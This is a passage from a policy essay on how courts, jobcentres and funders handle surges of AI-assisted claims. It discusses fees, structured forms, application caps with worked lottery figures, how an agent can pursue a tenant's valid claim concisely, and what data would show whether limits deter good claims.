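Governments added obstacles such as fees or blocks in 14 of the 84 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced AI tools in 21. Some obstacles were crude, such as when Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation by internet address, which can also shut out honest people on the same network. A more precise Dutch reform stopped companies from collecting fees for certain requests they file on other people's behalf, which leaves people free to apply for themselves.

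Identity checks deal with duplicate accounts. They can also help honest applicants, because an office that knows who is applying can fill in the details it already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though quality varies widely.

A structured form has fields for the decision's date, the disputed amount and the reason, with no space for a 300-page submission. This is easier for both claimants and staff. NRV proposes a version of this for the social courts, with digital access that guides people through their application. The form needs a free-text box for cases its designers didn't foresee, and the office has to keep another way to file for people who can't use the form. Schmitz and colleagues warn that large redesigns can take years or even decades, so governments tend to turn to fees once a surge has begun.

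AI processing can help sooner. The German judges' association, Deutscher Richterbund, says the courts can hardly cope without AI support designed for courts, according to *Richterbund fürchtet KI-erzeugte Klagewelle* (2026). The president of a Bavarian court also wants such support, but told the Bayerische Staatszeitung that the constitution rules out replacing a judge's decision with AI. A tool that sorts documents or checks whether a cited judgment exists fits within that limit. An AI summary is riskier because a judge who relies on it could miss a sentence that decides the case.

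### What an agent can do for someone with a valid claim

Suppose a jobcentre pays a tenant €80 a month too little for rent. The tenant asks an agent to do something about it. The agent should pursue the claim, because dropping it would save officials a few minutes and cost the tenant €960 a year. But it can do so in a way that takes little of their time:

- *File once.* The agent picks the right office and procedure instead of writing to five offices at once. It applies for an urgent ruling only if the tenant can't wait. The Duisburg court requires claimants to show that the matter is urgent as well as that their claim is probably justified.
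- *Keep it short.* Two pages can state the decision, the mistake, the correct amount and the evidence. If a judge needs two minutes a page, that takes 4 minutes to read instead of 40 for a twenty-page brief.
- *Avoid duplicates.* If a website returns an error after the agent presses "submit", the agent checks for a confirmation before trying again. It adds new evidence to the existing file and sends a reminder only when the normal waiting time has passed.
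- *Use the structured form* if there is one, and attach only the documents it asks for.
- *Check every citation.* An invented judgment wastes the court's time and makes the rest of the letter less believable.

For an information request, the agent should first look for the document among those the agency has already published.

Almost all of this helps the user too. The Duisburg court says that very long texts make it much harder to find the legal core, so a short letter is more likely to be understood. Even an agent that cared only about its user would therefore have a reason to be brief. The agent should also tell the user plainly if the claim looks hopeless, and leave the decision to them.

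### When other people's agents show no restraint

Critics object that restraint only favours people whose agents show none. Whether they are right depends on how the public body counts requests.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 small grants and the funder draws the winners at random. With one application each, everyone has a 10% chance. If 100 of them have their agents submit ten versions each, the total rises to 1,900 applications. The table shows how many grants an applicant would win on average under different caps.

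| Cap per person | Applicant who sends one | Applicant who sends as many as allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten sent) | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Six | 0.067 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The objection is correct when there is no cap, because the other 900 people lose nearly half of their chances by holding back. A cap of six applications, the number NIH chose, reduces this disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it. Extra applications help less at NIH than in a lottery because NIH ranks them by merit, but they still give a researcher more chances.

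The funder can fix the problem by counting people rather than applications. An agent can't fix it by sending ten versions too, because if all 1,000 people did that, everyone would be back at 10% and the funder would have 10,000 applications to process. The agent can tell its user that the rules reward repeated applications and suggest complaining to the funder. If the rules explicitly allow several different applications, the user may reasonably want to submit more than one.

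The objection is weaker against keeping requests short. A long brief doesn't move its sender ahead in a queue, so a tenant who writes two pages doesn't lose their place to someone who writes 200. The tenant does have to wait while a judge reads the 200 pages, but writing more wouldn't shorten that wait. A court could even reward short requests by giving standard forms a faster queue, as long as it reserved enough time to keep complicated cases moving.

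Voluntary waiting is the form of restraint that others can most easily exploit. If an agent holds back a valid claim because the office is busy, other people's agents use the capacity it leaves free, and the user may miss a deadline. An agent should delay a claim only if the user loses nothing by it.

### Data that would settle the question

Before capping requests, public bodies would need to know how many each person sends. If 1% of applicants take up half the staff time, a cap can protect the rest, but if nearly everyone applies once, the office needs better forms or more staff instead. German courts don't yet record which submissions AI helped to write, according to Walsroder Zeitung, and a count of cases alone doesn't show how long each one takes to read.

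They would also need to know whom a limit deters. A government that introduces a fee could start with a random selection of offices and compare them with the rest. The useful figure is

share of deterred claims that were good = fall in successful claims ÷ fall in all claims

Suppose offices without a fee receive 10,000 claims, of which 3,300 succeed, and an equal number of similar offices with a fee receive 8,000. If 2,600 of those succeed, 700 of the 2,000 deterred claims, or 35%, were good, so the fee would have deterred good claims about as often as bad ones. If 3,200 succeed, only 5% of the deterred claims were good, as the fee's supporters hoped. Researchers should calculate this percentage separately for people with low incomes, disabilities or little knowledge of the language, because an acceptable average could hide a large loss for them.

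Court records don't show people who were entitled to something and never claimed it. To find them, independent reviewers could check a random sample of benefit decisions for mistakes and count how many of the people affected had objected. According to Sell, mistakes or omissions by the authorities led to 51% of the successful objections against jobcentres in 2025. A jobcentre that made fewer errors would therefore receive fewer objection letters.
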